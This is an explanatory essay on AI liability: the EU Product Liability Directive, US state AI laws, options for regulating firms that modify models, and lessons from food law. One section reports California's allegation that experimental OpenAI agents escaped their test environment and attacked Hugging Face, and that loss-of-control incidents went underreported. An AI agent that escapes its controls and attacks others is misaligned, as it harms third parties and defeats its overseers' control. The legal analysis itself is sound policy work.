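The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for lost money. A patient harmed by a wrong prescription from the clinic's agent could claim under the directive, but a bank's customer couldn't use it to recover losses from an agent's bad trades.

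Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, points out that even after the sale, a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, while it controls the software. This gives the clinic some protection if a new version of the summariser is worse than the one it tested.

If the summariser omits a penicillin allergy and a patient is injured, the software firm is liable as the manufacturer of the summariser. The developer is also liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the base model made the summariser defective. The two companies are then jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the full amount from either.

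The doctor's failure to open the full notes doesn't reduce what the companies owe the patient, although they may be able to recover part of the money from the clinic. In the Butz case, by contrast, American judges excused the Salmonella in raw meat because they expected cooks to take care.

The patient still has to show that the product was defective. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the patient has shown that it is likely. This should help the patient when the developer blames the fine-tuning and the software firm blames the base model.

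The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A firm that builds a commercial product on a free and open-source model is liable to the injured person for defects in the model as well as in its own work, so it has good reason to test the model first.

Member states have to put the directive into national law, and Austria looks certain to be late. On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that the consultation on Austria's draft law had ended on 12 November and that no government bill had reached parliament. Until the law passes, someone injured by software in Austria would have to rely mainly on the older rules, which legislators wrote for physical goods.

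The Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive to help people sue over AI harm caused by someone's fault, but later withdrew it. The centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member who supported such rules said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

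In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) writes that incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate, including over harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover such harm, because it applies only to products a company has put on the market. It also compensates individuals, not businesses.

### State laws in America

American states have written most of the country's AI rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to large developers and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law places duties on the clinic or a small software firm.

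Colorado passed a law in 2024 that covered more of the chain. It required developers to tell deployers about known risks of discrimination. Deployers had to assess their systems and tell people when AI played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans or health care. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before any of these duties took effect.

Some federal politicians want to override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges.

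### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of experimental agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's test environment attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately leaves them out of some experiments.

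The agents were still in testing, so no deployer or end user could have stopped them. The only protections were OpenAI's controls and Hugging Face's security. The state argues in its complaint that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. In Calabresi's terms, it treats the developer as the cheapest avoider, which seems right for an accident inside the developer's own laboratory.

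In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is relying on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

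OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Options for downstream developers

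Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with companies that modify other companies' models.

| Option | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | They must test a modified model for new dangers | A regulator can act directly against the company that raised the risk | There are thousands of them, and many lack the money or the access to the model that they would need |
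| Make upstream developers control modification | They must check customers, monitor fine-tuning and cut off customers who break the rules | There are few companies to regulate | Many of these controls are impractical for open models |
| Issue guidance or clarify liability law | Government publishes good practice | Small firms have fewer rules to follow | Companies may ignore the guidance, and liability applies only after harm |

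The number of organisations involved is a serious problem for the first option. More than 18,000 were using Microsoft's service for accessing and adapting OpenAI's models by late 2023, up from about 1,000 early that year. A regulator couldn't examine every modified model, and strict rules might drive small firms out of the market.

The second option resembles the EU's control of explosives. Anyone who sells ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs, must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. A developer could similarly vet customers before letting them fine-tune a model heavily on its servers, and stop them if they trained it on material about biological weapons. But a developer responsible for every modification might forbid useful ones. It would also have to monitor its customers closely, which could expose the clinic's patient notes to another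 company. And if the rules applied only to the original developer, it could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. Any law on upstream developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and be ready to regulate some downstream developers directly.

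They suggest that such rules could apply to someone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly weakens its safeguards significantly or has another reason to think the risk may have become unacceptable. That person would have to register and show that the modified model is still safe enough. Unlike the Commission's threshold, this test would cover someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards using $100 of computing.

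It would be hard to enforce against an anonymous person with a downloaded model, but it would clearly apply to a company that sold the result. The weaker part of the plan is waiting for evidence of harm. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that confirmed cases are scarce, partly because news reports rarely establish whether someone had modified the model. If nobody records modifications, evidence may stay scarce even if harm grows. A simple registration or record-keeping rule could come first.

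BSA, a trade association of software companies, argues in its position paper *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that developers, integrators and deployers should each have responsibilities that fit their role. This is reasonable, because it would be pointless to make the clinic's software firm answer for training data it has never seen. The AI Act largely follows the same principle.

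However, dividing duties by role doesn't settle who should look for faults that arise when one company's work is combined with another's. In the earlier example, the base model gives less weight to the middle of a long document, and the software firm puts the allergy list there. Even if the developer documents its model properly and the firm tests its own software, both could miss the fault. The software firm is the obvious choice to do the necessary testing of the finished product on realistic cases, but the AI Act requires it to do so only if the summariser is high-risk.

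### How food law covers every stage

Under the EU's General Food Law (Regulation 178/2002), every food and feed business must make sure its products meet the legal requirements at the stages it controls, and check that they do. The feed mill, the farm, the slaughterhouse and the shop all have this duty at the same time. Stricter rules, such as the infection targets for flocks, add to the general duty and don't replace it. A slaughterhouse therefore can't ignore contamination on the grounds that the farm should have prevented it.

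The law also connects the stages by requiring each business to know who supplied a product and which businesses received it, a rule Williams and colleagues describe as "one step back – one step forward". If a business has reason to think unsafe food has left its control, it must start withdrawing the food and tell the authorities. Investigators can then trace a contaminated ingredient back to its source and forward to the other products that contain it.

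The AI Act creates some of these connections. Model providers must pass information down the chain, and providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the authorities. Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to the system's provider. But suppose the summariser is not high-risk, and the clinic discovers that it drops allergies from long notes. The Act doesn't require the clinic to tell the software firm, or the firm to warn its other customers. The model's developer may never hear about the fault, so other products built on the same model could keep making the same mistake.

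The Product Liability Directive fills part of this gap, because a company that ignores a dangerous fault it knows about may have to compensate anyone the fault injures. But that threat is weak if patients never learn that a summary contributed to their injury. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require downstream developers to record which model they started from and how they changed it. Adding a duty to report serious faults to suppliers and customers would bring the rules closer to food law and would cost a small firm much less than testing the base model.

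A general duty like the one in food law would be harder to apply to AI. A slaughterhouse controls a carcass while it is in the building, but a developer can update a hosted model while a clinic decides how to use it, so both can control it at the same time. An AI error is also harder to trace to its source than Salmonella, so records of model versions and modifications would have to provide some of the evidence that laboratory tests provide for food.
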